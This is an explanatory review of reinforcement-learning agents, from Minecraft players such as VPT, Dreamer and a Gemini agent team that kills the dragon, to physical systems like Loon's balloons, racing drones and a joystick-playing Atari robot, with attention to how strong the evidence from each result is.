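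Dreamer can learn a lot without rewards, which matters in Minecraft because rewards are rare there. Its performance fell much more when Hafner and colleagues stopped the prediction of observations from shaping the network than when they stopped the prediction of rewards and values from shaping it.

All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed. None of the other algorithms in the comparison found any. But at the end of training, DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, or one in 250. Episodes last up to 30 minutes, so it averaged one diamond in up to 125 hours of play.

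DreamerV3 learned without data from human play, but its setup relied on human knowledge of the game. The agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image and counts of everything in its inventory. It earned a point for each of 12 items, from the first log to the diamond, which someone who knew the game had to choose. It also had single commands for crafting, and a setting let it break blocks without holding a key down for long.

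That last setting probably made a big difference. With the ordinary controls, collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A policy that randomly attacks half the time has about a 1 in 10^18 chance of doing this.

### Learning from recordings of people

OpenAI faced this problem with the ordinary mouse and keyboard, and used online videos to get past it. The videos show what a player saw but not which keys they pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, therefore paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to work out each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because a leftward mouse movement can be inferred from the view swinging left, whatever the player's reason for turning.

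The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the players. With imitation alone, the second network made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Baker and colleagues next used reinforcement learning, with rewards for the items leading to a diamond pickaxe, and compared three starting points.

- **Random weights:** the agent earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.
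- **Imitation of all the videos:** the agent learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but not to smelt the iron.
- **Extra imitation of videos about the early game:** the agent made iron pickaxes in over 80% of its ten-minute episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

People given the same goal and the same ten minutes managed these in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes.

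This comparison is properly controlled, and it shows why imitation helped. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the agent sometimes produces it. The imitator did useful things rarely, but often enough for rewards to reinforce them. The researchers also penalised the policy for diverging from the imitator. Without this penalty, the agent never got past early items such as crafting tables. It had probably forgotten the later skills while learning to chop wood, before it could be rewarded for them.

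Dreamer's successor, Dreamer 4, also learns from people. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it only 2,541 hours of the paid players' recordings and didn't let it interact with the game until the final test. They had robots in mind, since letting a robot practise with a half-trained policy can be dangerous. Dreamer 4 first imitates the players, then improves by reinforcement learning inside its world model. Playing from the screen with mouse and keyboard, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and got a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven. A fixed list of subgoals guided it through each episode. The diamond rate isn't directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, since the controls and time limits differed.

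In one experiment, they trained the world model on video from all three dimensions but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld, where the game begins. The Nether and the End look completely different. In those two dimensions, the model still got 76% to 80% of the benefit of having all the actions, on two measures of image accuracy. In an earlier trial without any video of the Nether, its predictions there were poor. So the model could apply what it had learned about actions to places where it had never been shown any, provided it had seen video of those places.

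*A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model*, published by the robotics company Pantograph in July 2026, takes the use of video further. Its largest model, Pan, receives its goal as a picture, such as a house with a wooden floor. To train it without having to define a reward, Pantograph treats a later frame of each video as the goal of the earlier frames. Video of a player who gave up on building a house after one wall is therefore still a good example of how to build a wall. The model learns from the videos roughly how likely the current situation is to lead to the goal picture, then learns to act from a smaller set of recordings that include actions. If placing a block raises that likelihood from 30% to 35% and turning away lowers it to 20%, the model should place the block.

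Pantograph reports that Pan can fight, look for particular objects and build structures from goal pictures that it did not train on. This is useful because the owner can ask for something new without retraining the agent. But the new structures are still made of Minecraft blocks, and somebody must be able to show what the goal looks like. A picture of the robot's lab could show the robot where to go, but it would still need to know how the lift works.

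### Four language-model agents and the dragon

In 2025 Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind VPT, told Scientific American that killing the dragon was an even bigger target for AI than finding diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that a team of four AI agents has killed the dragon. Each was a copy of the same general-purpose coding agent, running on Google's model Gemini 4 Argon. Their instructions about the game were a single paragraph that told them to defeat the dragon and let them decide how to divide the work.

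The agents wrote short programs with Mineflayer, a public library for controlling Minecraft characters, and read the text that came back instead of looking at the screen. A program could make a character walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron nearby. Mineflayer reports exactly which blocks and creatures are near, including blocks hidden behind rock, and an add-on plans routes around obstacles. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from pixels, as SIMA 2 does, remains much harder.

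The team made iron tools, found diamonds and opened a portal to the Nether in less than two hours. Finding the portal to the End took longer. An Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest one when a player throws it, so one agent threw two eyes from different places, recorded their paths and calculated where the lines crossed. The estimated location was 43 metres from the portal room, which was well over a kilometre from the team's base. All four agents could read each other's notes. When one found a fault in the way Mineflayer crafts items, it warned the others, and a function with the fix appears in 655 of their programs.

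The fight in the End lasted nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one of the agents pointed out that crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon. Guides to the game explain this, so Gemini had very probably seen it in training, yet the agents spent more than seven hours in the End before acting on it. They then climbed stacks of dirt and destroyed all ten crystals. The dragon died 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program. By then the agents had written 2,783 programs, of which 22% ended in an error, and had died 605 times.

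Shortly before, other people had used language models to kill the dragon, but with more help or in an easier world. According to Faldor and colleagues, one project gave a Claude Opus 5 agent 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and another used a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty.

| Agent | Observes | Acts through | Starts from | Goal and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Small image, inventory, health | Simplified commands | Random weights | Diamond in 0.4% of 30-minute episodes |
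| VPT | Screen | Mouse and keyboard | 70,000 hours of video | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of 10-minute episodes |
| Dreamer 4 | Screen | Mouse and keyboard | 2,541 hours of recorded play | Diamond in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |
| Pan | Screen and a goal picture | Game actions | Internet video, some recorded actions | Builds, fights and explores to match the picture |
| Gemini team | Text with exact positions | Programs | General training, including much about Minecraft | Killed the dragon in one run |

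The Gemini team in the last row had more knowledge than any of the others, and an easier way of seeing and moving. The table doesn't separate the effects of these advantages, so it doesn't show that language models have beaten reinforcement learning at Minecraft.

### How much one run can show

This single run shows that general-purpose agents with no Minecraft-specific tools can get through a day of dependent steps without accumulated errors leaving them hopelessly stuck, which a sceptic could previously have doubted. The evidence is stronger because this was the first launch the researchers tried, so they didn't pick the best of many.

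One successful run is weak evidence of how often such a team would succeed. Even a team that succeeds in only 5% of runs could succeed on its first attempt. Ten successes in ten runs would be much more informative, because a team with a success rate below 74% would achieve that less than 5% of the time. The run cost about $520 at list prices, so repeating it is affordable. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) divides the dragon task into 24 milestones, so researchers can also learn from failed runs by measuring how far a team got.

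Without a comparison group, the run can't show how much each part of the set-up contributed. One agent might have done as well as four. The shared notes look important, but nobody ran the team without them. VPT's comparison of three starting points is less spectacular than killing the dragon, but it provides better evidence about causes.

The game's penalties for failure were also mild. On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. An agent that died respawned and could sometimes recover its belongings, and the team even jumped into the void deliberately to get home quickly. Learning through 605 deaths wouldn't be possible for a delivery robot facing physical hazards such as lift shafts.

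Most importantly for an open-ended world, the agents already knew the game's rules, even though the map was new. Faldor and colleagues say the run tests whether an agent can turn what it knows about Minecraft into working programs, not whether it can play a game it has never seen. They could test that by changing the recipes, or by making the crystals harm the dragon instead of healing it. The agents might well adapt, since they checked the results of their actions and wrote down what went wrong, but they might also spend hours following advice that was no longer true.

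### Should an agent begin with what people know?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, has said on a podcast that language models are powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and that he wants AI to "discover new things that humans don't know" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is committed to reinforcement learning and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*).

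Sutton and Khurram Javed have a different emphasis at Oak Lab, which they announced in July. They want an agent that learns all the time on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of new ideas. Sutton therefore objects to how networks learn as well as to what they learn from.

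The best evidence for learning from experience is still AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and within a day overtook a similar network trained on them. Human data contains people's mistakes and blind spots, and training an agent to imitate that data doesn't reward it for doing better. Kahn adds that human raters might have marked down AlphaGo's move 37 because it looked like a mistake.

The strongest reply is that Minecraft is harder to learn from scratch than Go. A Go program knows the rules, gets a clear result after every game and can play millions of games. An agent that started from nothing in Minecraft, using the ordinary controls, couldn't reliably collect wood. Agents that start from human knowledge can also go beyond it. VPT's agent began as a weak imitator of people but ended up collecting diamonds slightly more often than they did. The version of AlphaGo that played move 37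 had first learned from human games. The objection about raters is a good argument against using human approval as the reward, but it doesn't apply to VPT, whose reward came from the game.

Silver's side can answer that starting from human knowledge holds an agent back later. Both VPT and Dreamer 4 are penalized for straying from the policy that imitates people. The penalty keeps them from forgetting useful skills, but it would also discourage a strategy that no person would use. DreamerV3 also shows that an agent can find diamonds without imitating anyone if the controls are simple enough. Better exploration might one day remove the need for that help, but it hasn't yet.

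A third group of researchers think more data of either kind will not be enough without the right structure. Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that people learn quickly because they understand the world in terms of objects, causes and other people's intentions. Their example was Frostbite, an Atari game about hopping across ice floes, which DQN played badly despite 38 days of practice. A person can also switch at once to a new goal in the game, such as getting the lowest possible score. Delfosse and colleagues see a similar lack of human-like understanding in the agents that failed their simplified Atari games. An agent that understood what makes a ball move would not play worse because its opponent stood still.

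The best-known reply, Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, predates the dispute. As The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises it, people keep building their own intuitions into algorithms, and methods that learn with a lot of computation and little built-in knowledge keep overtaking those algorithms. In Frostbite, for example, DreamerV3 had no built-in idea of an object, yet it reached 78% of the human level after two hours of play and nearly ten times the human level after 38 days, according to Hafner and colleagues. Agents given a list of objects still performed worse in the altered Atari games.

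But a high score in Frostbite addresses only the complaint about learning speed. It doesn't show that DreamerV3 could switch to a new goal or cope if the ice floes behaved differently. Lake and colleagues also leave open whether a machine's understanding of objects and causes should be built in or learned. If it can be learned, training on large amounts of video or text may be a practical way to get it, and Lake and colleagues disagree less than they appear to with the people who take that approach.

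For getting started in a large world, the evidence favours pretraining on human data and then using reinforcement learning. VPT compared starting points directly and found a huge gap between them. However, this approach has mostly been tested on things that people had already recorded. Dreamer 4's world model predicted the Nether badly until it was trained on video of it, and Gemini had been trained on text about the dragon. Silver and Sutton are right that where no such records exist, an agent will have to learn from its own attempts, whatever its pretraining. This is a good reason to work on agents that can learn from a few attempts instead of needing 605 deaths.

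## Physical machines: learned control outside the simulator

A physical machine can break when it falls, and the world keeps moving while its computer chooses an action. In contrast, a Minecraft character comes back after it dies, and an Atari emulator normally waits for the agent to act. Most engineers therefore train a policy in a simulator and transfer it to the machine, though a few train it on the machine itself.

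### A robot with a joystick

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Atari games as a person would. A camera films a small screen, a desktop computer picks one of the 18 actions, and three motors move an ordinary Atari joystick. The game runs at 60 frames a second whether or not the agent has picked an action. The parts cost less than $1,000.

The agent is related to DQN and starts from random weights, with no training in an emulator. It shrinks each camera image to 128 by 128 colour pixels and blends it into a running average of earlier images, which replaces DQN's stack of four screens. It also feeds the network a running average of its recent actions. It chooses an action fifteen times a second, sends it to the motors immediately, and learns in the time left before the next image. Each update uses 16 stored moves, always including the 4 newest.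 About 1.6% of its actions are random.

Its learning target adds up the rewards of the next 12 camera frames before relying on an estimate:

target = r₁ + 0.99 r₂ + … + 0.99¹¹ r₁₂ + 0.99¹² × (estimated value after 12 frames)

The system takes about 165 milliseconds, or five camera frames, to show a picture, capture it and move the joystick. DQN's one-step target would end before the joystick had moved, so the longer target of twelve frames, or 0.4 seconds, probably helps the agent connect an action with its result.

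The agent trained for five and a half hours on each of six games: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Javed and colleagues repeated each run four or five times with the same settings, and the agent improved in every game. The runs took about 145 hours in total, without human intervention. The paper reports the average reward per step since the start of training, which includes the agent's early mistakes and can't be compared with standard Atari scores. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn from a camera in real time, but it doesn't show how close the agent came to human play.

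### What goes wrong between the emulator and the desk

A ball that crosses the screen in one second covers a sixth of the way during the 165-millisecond delay, so the agent has to aim for where the ball will be. John Carmack, the games programmer who founded the company behind the project, discussed such problems in Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025). Most older methods that learn values without a world model cope with added delay, though their scores fall gradually, sooner in Breakout than in Ms. Pac-Man. Many of the newer, stronger agents "fall apart" because they make predictions as if an action took effect immediately, and so credit their latest action with changes on the screen that an earlier one caused.

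Programming the same delay into the agent's model would recover much of the loss, but Carmack regards this as avoiding the problem. A single programmed delay also wouldn't exactly match the real one, which varies with the movement. Javed and colleagues measured delays of 123 to 165 milliseconds for different pairs of joystick positions.

**Camera position.** An agent can learn from a fixed camera's uncropped image, according to the slides of the same talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*. But what it learns is useless on a set-up where the screen appears elsewhere in the picture. The team solved this by putting square markers at the corners of the screen, which ordinary software uses to find the game and straighten the image.

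In 2025 the team did not yet know how well a trained agent would transfer to different lighting, although convolutional networks tolerated many kinds of image distortion. Poor light could also stop the software from recognising the markers. The later Physical Atari system shows its markers on the lit screen and uses a camera with manually fixed focus and exposure.

**Unintended movements.** A real joystick has to pass through other positions on its way to the chosen one, and the game responds to those too. In Atlantis, where the stick's direction selects the gun, this made the wrong gun fire. The agent can learn to allow for such effects if the network is given the agent's recent actions. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot*, a personal project, builds the effect into the simulator. When the agent switches from down to up, the simulated stick might stay down for four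 frames and in neutral for four more before reaching up.

Carmack found reading the score the trickiest part. Some games hide the score or move it around, and misreading a digit gives the agent a false reward. Physical Atari avoids the problem by showing the reward as another marker. It therefore tests whether a robot can learn from a camera, but not whether it can work out for itself when it has succeeded.

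The most informative experiment changed only the robot's body. Javed and colleagues trained agents for six hours, froze them, and tested each one on its own robot and on another built to the same design. The agents did worse on the other robot in all six games, even though switching robots is a much smaller change than a lift in the delivery robot's building. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. Agents that were allowed to continue learning on the new body in Pong and Kangaroo improved. This follow-up covers only two games with two or three runs each, but it agrees with the recovery experiments in small simulated worlds.

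### Domain randomisation

If two robots of the same design differ this much, a simulator will differ from both. Domain randomisation tries to make the difference harmless. In every simulated episode, engineers draw properties such as friction, mass or lighting from a chosen range, and they train one policy on all the resulting variants. The policy maximises

average return = Σ p(ξ) G(ξ)

where ξ is one setting of the simulator, p(ξ) is how often training uses it, and G(ξ) is the policy's return in that setting. If the range is wide enough, reality looks to the policy like one more variant.

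Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a glass door and has to stop before hitting it. Its braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient of the floor and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². The simulator draws μ from 0.2 to 0.5, and the penalty for hitting the door is high. The policy can't sense the friction, so it learns to brake 26 cm from the door, just enough to stop on the most slippery floor in training.

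| Friction of the real floor | In the trained range? | Braking distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 10 cm | Stops 16 cm from the door |
| 0.3 | Yes | 17 cm | Stops 9 cm from the door |
| 0.1 (wet) | No | 51 cm | Hits the door at 0.7 m/s |

The engineers could extend the range down to 0.1. The robot would then brake 51 cm from every door, and its deliveries would take longer on dry floors. A policy with memory could avoid this delay by noticing how well the wheels grip and adjusting, as the Adaptive Agent adjusted to hidden rules. But, as with generated game levels, extending the range of one property doesn't help with another that the engineers didn't think to vary.

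*KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot built at ETH Zürich to play KLASK, a table-top game in which each player moves a striker with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the other's goal. The policies were trained with domain randomisation in a simulator that varied properties such as friction, bounce and the ball's mass, but idealised the motors. They failed immediately on the real table because they required movements that the motors couldn't carry out.

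The team solved this by recording the motors for less than half an hour and training a small network to predict the striker's next velocity from the last ten steps (0.2 seconds) of commands and velocities. A policy trained in the simulator with this network worked on the real table without further training, even with randomisation switched off. In this case, modelling the motors accurately mattered more than randomising several other properties.

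The transferred policy defended well at times but won only one of ten games against a recreational player. It often chose a suitable direction but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 cm. The policy received positions and velocities that conventional software computed from the camera's images, not the images themselves.

### Loon's balloons

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. A balloon can only rise, sink or stay at its height, so it steers by moving into a layer where the wind blows the right way. The usual task was to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground.

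The controller received processed measurements, such as the balloon's battery level and the estimated winds above and below it. The balloon could measure the wind only where it was and where it had just been. A statistical method called a Gaussian process combined these readings with weather forecasts to estimate the wind at each height and the likely error in each estimate. The network received both, so it could treat uncertain estimates differently from reliable ones.

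It learned over tens of millions of simulated flight hours by distributional Q-learning, which predicts the spread of possible returns. The simulator added random noise to historical winds, a form of domain randomisation. According to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), training took more than a month. *How to Drive a Balloon* reports that the reward halved with every 100 km the balloon strayed.

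In July 2019, Loon flew a balloon with a learned controller over Peru, near another that used StationSeeker, the company's hand-designed system. The learned controller stayed closer to its target. Candido (2020), Loon's technology chief, had spent years working on StationSeeker and describes the result as a personal defeat in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Because one pair of flights could have been luck, the company then ran a 39-day test over a part of the Pacific where StationSeeker was known to do very well. A newer learned controller flew for nearly 3,000 hours. *How to Drive a Balloon* reports that it spent 7% more time on target and used 4 watts less power.

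Loon then used the controller in its normal operations, a stage few learned policies had reached at the time. A separate safety layer always surrounded the network. Candido's account includes little about failures and omits how often the safety layer intervened. Loon closed in 2021.

The result shows that learning beat one hand-designed system, but not that the task needed learning. In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the learned controller against a planner that simulates the next 12 hours, improves its plan step by step, and repeats the process every 72 minutes. Both had the same wind estimates in 10,000 simulated two-day flights.

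| | Planner | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Low-battery violations per flight | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per step | 0.131 s | 0.001 s |

The planner had an advantage because it used the simulator's own equations, which a real balloon would follow only roughly, but it still won when given a much cruder model of the balloon. The extra computing time hardly matters for a machine that acts every three minutes.

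The learned controller coped better with bad forecasts. As the researchers increased the forecast errors, the planner's lead shrank, and it disappeared at about three times the normal error. The planner treats its wind estimates as true, however doubtful they are. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that the learned controller may be protected because its designers capped the wind speeds that the network receives, so an extreme wind looks like a strong but familiar one. If so, the robustness came partly from engineering and not only from learning.

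### Racing drones

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a small drone that raced human champions through a course of gates. One network found the corners of the gates in images from an onboard camera, and conventional software combined the corners with data from onboard motion sensors to estimate the drone's position, speed and orientation. The policy, a small network, received these estimates rather than the images and turned them into commands for thrust and rotation.

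Swift learned to race in a simulator in under an hour. The team then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight and measured how the real drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones. They added these differences to the simulator, including random errors in the position estimates, and continued training there. This method is closer to measuring the real motors, as was done for KlaskTron, than to drawing every property from a wide range.

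Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions and flew the fastest race of the contest. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. The human pilots could often keep flying after a crash, but Swift had not been trained to recover from one. It was also prepared only for a known track, and its vision system relied on that track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could have made the system fail.

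In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat former world champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. It used a single forward-facing camera, and its network commanded the motors directly, without the conventional controller that carried out Swift's commands. Races are a good test of speed because people set the standard, but they are a weaker test of whether learning beats other kinds of control. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) finds that earlier comparisons between learned and conventional drone controllers are confounded because different research communities prepare their controllers in different ways.

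### Robot arms that learn from their own attempts

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has used reinforcement learning to improve how robot arms perform real tasks. Its paper *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model first learned by imitating people operating robots by remote control, so it didn't need a simulator for its initial skills.

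The robots then attempted tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned from these records to predict how long the task would still take, giving a spread of possible times instead of a single number. If a movement brought success closer than expected, the training marked it as good. Suppose the network predicts 40 seconds of work left, and the robot spends 2 seconds picking up a cup. If the prediction is now 30 seconds instead of the expected 38, the movement saved 8 seconds. If the cup slips and the prediction rises to 50, the movement lost 12 seconds. The policy trains on both kinds of movement, with the mark as part of its input. When the policy later controls the robot, the mark is always set to good.

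On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Of the three field-tested systems, only this one has a policy that acts directly on camera images, and it also relied most on human demonstrations. The training improved performance on tasks that people had chosen and could demonstrate, so the results don't show how the arm would handle a coffee machine that works on a different principle.

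### The people around the machines

A real machine that is learning usually needs somebody to put it back at the start after each attempt. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, avoid this with a four-legged robot that earns reward for moving in a given direction. When the robot leaves a circle, the rewarded direction reverses, so it has to walk back. This way, the robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour with either of two quite different algorithms. The table compares the support each machine needed.

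| Machine | What the policy receives | Where it learned | Support from people and other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Atari | Camera image, recent actions | On the robot | Markers for the screen and reward, a reflex that protects the motors |
| Open Ant | 24 numbers, such as joint angles | On the robot, or in simulation | Overhead camera that computes the reward, power cable |
| KlaskTron | Positions and velocities | In simulation | Image processing, measured motor model, hand-designed rewards |
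| Loon | Wind estimates, balloon's condition | In simulation | Wind estimation, safety layer |
| Swift | Estimated position and speed, next gate | In simulation, corrected with real flights | Gate detector, a track known in advance |
| Robot arms | Camera images, instruction | From demonstrations and real attempts | Remote operators, labels for success |

Physical Atari ran for 145 hours without intervention, but only after many repairs. Plastic gears wore out, screws came loose, and jerky movements damaged the joystick. The team fitted metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a reflex that releases a motor for a thousandth of a second when it draws too much current. The agent's learning was still real, but these changes meant it didn't have to learn to avoid breaking the joystick.

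Published demonstrations also tend to leave out the attempts that didn't work. If a laboratory tries 20 tasks and has a 10% chance of a good result on each, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one success to film. In one earlier drone project, dozens of agents learned to fly well in simulation, but only one was controllable on the real drone. A genuine video of that flight would have been very misleading about how often the agents worked outside the simulator.

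Even careful papers involve choices of this kind. In 2025 Keen Technologies listed eight games for its robot, partly because pressing the joystick button restarts them. The 2026 paper reports six games, and only Ms. Pac-Man is on both lists. The new screen device removed some of the old restrictions, which may justify the change, but the paper's results don't cover the other seven games on the 2025 list, Montezuma's Revenge, or any other game where rewards are rare.

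Loon's Pacific test and the exchange of robot bodies are less open to this problem because each compared two conditions on the same task. Ramachandran and colleagues list all ten games against their human opponent, including the nine the robot lost. An engineer can use such a record to estimate how often a machine will fail at the tested task. To estimate how likely the delivery robot is to fail when it first encounters a lift, the engineer would also need trials in which somebody had changed the building without telling the robot's designers.
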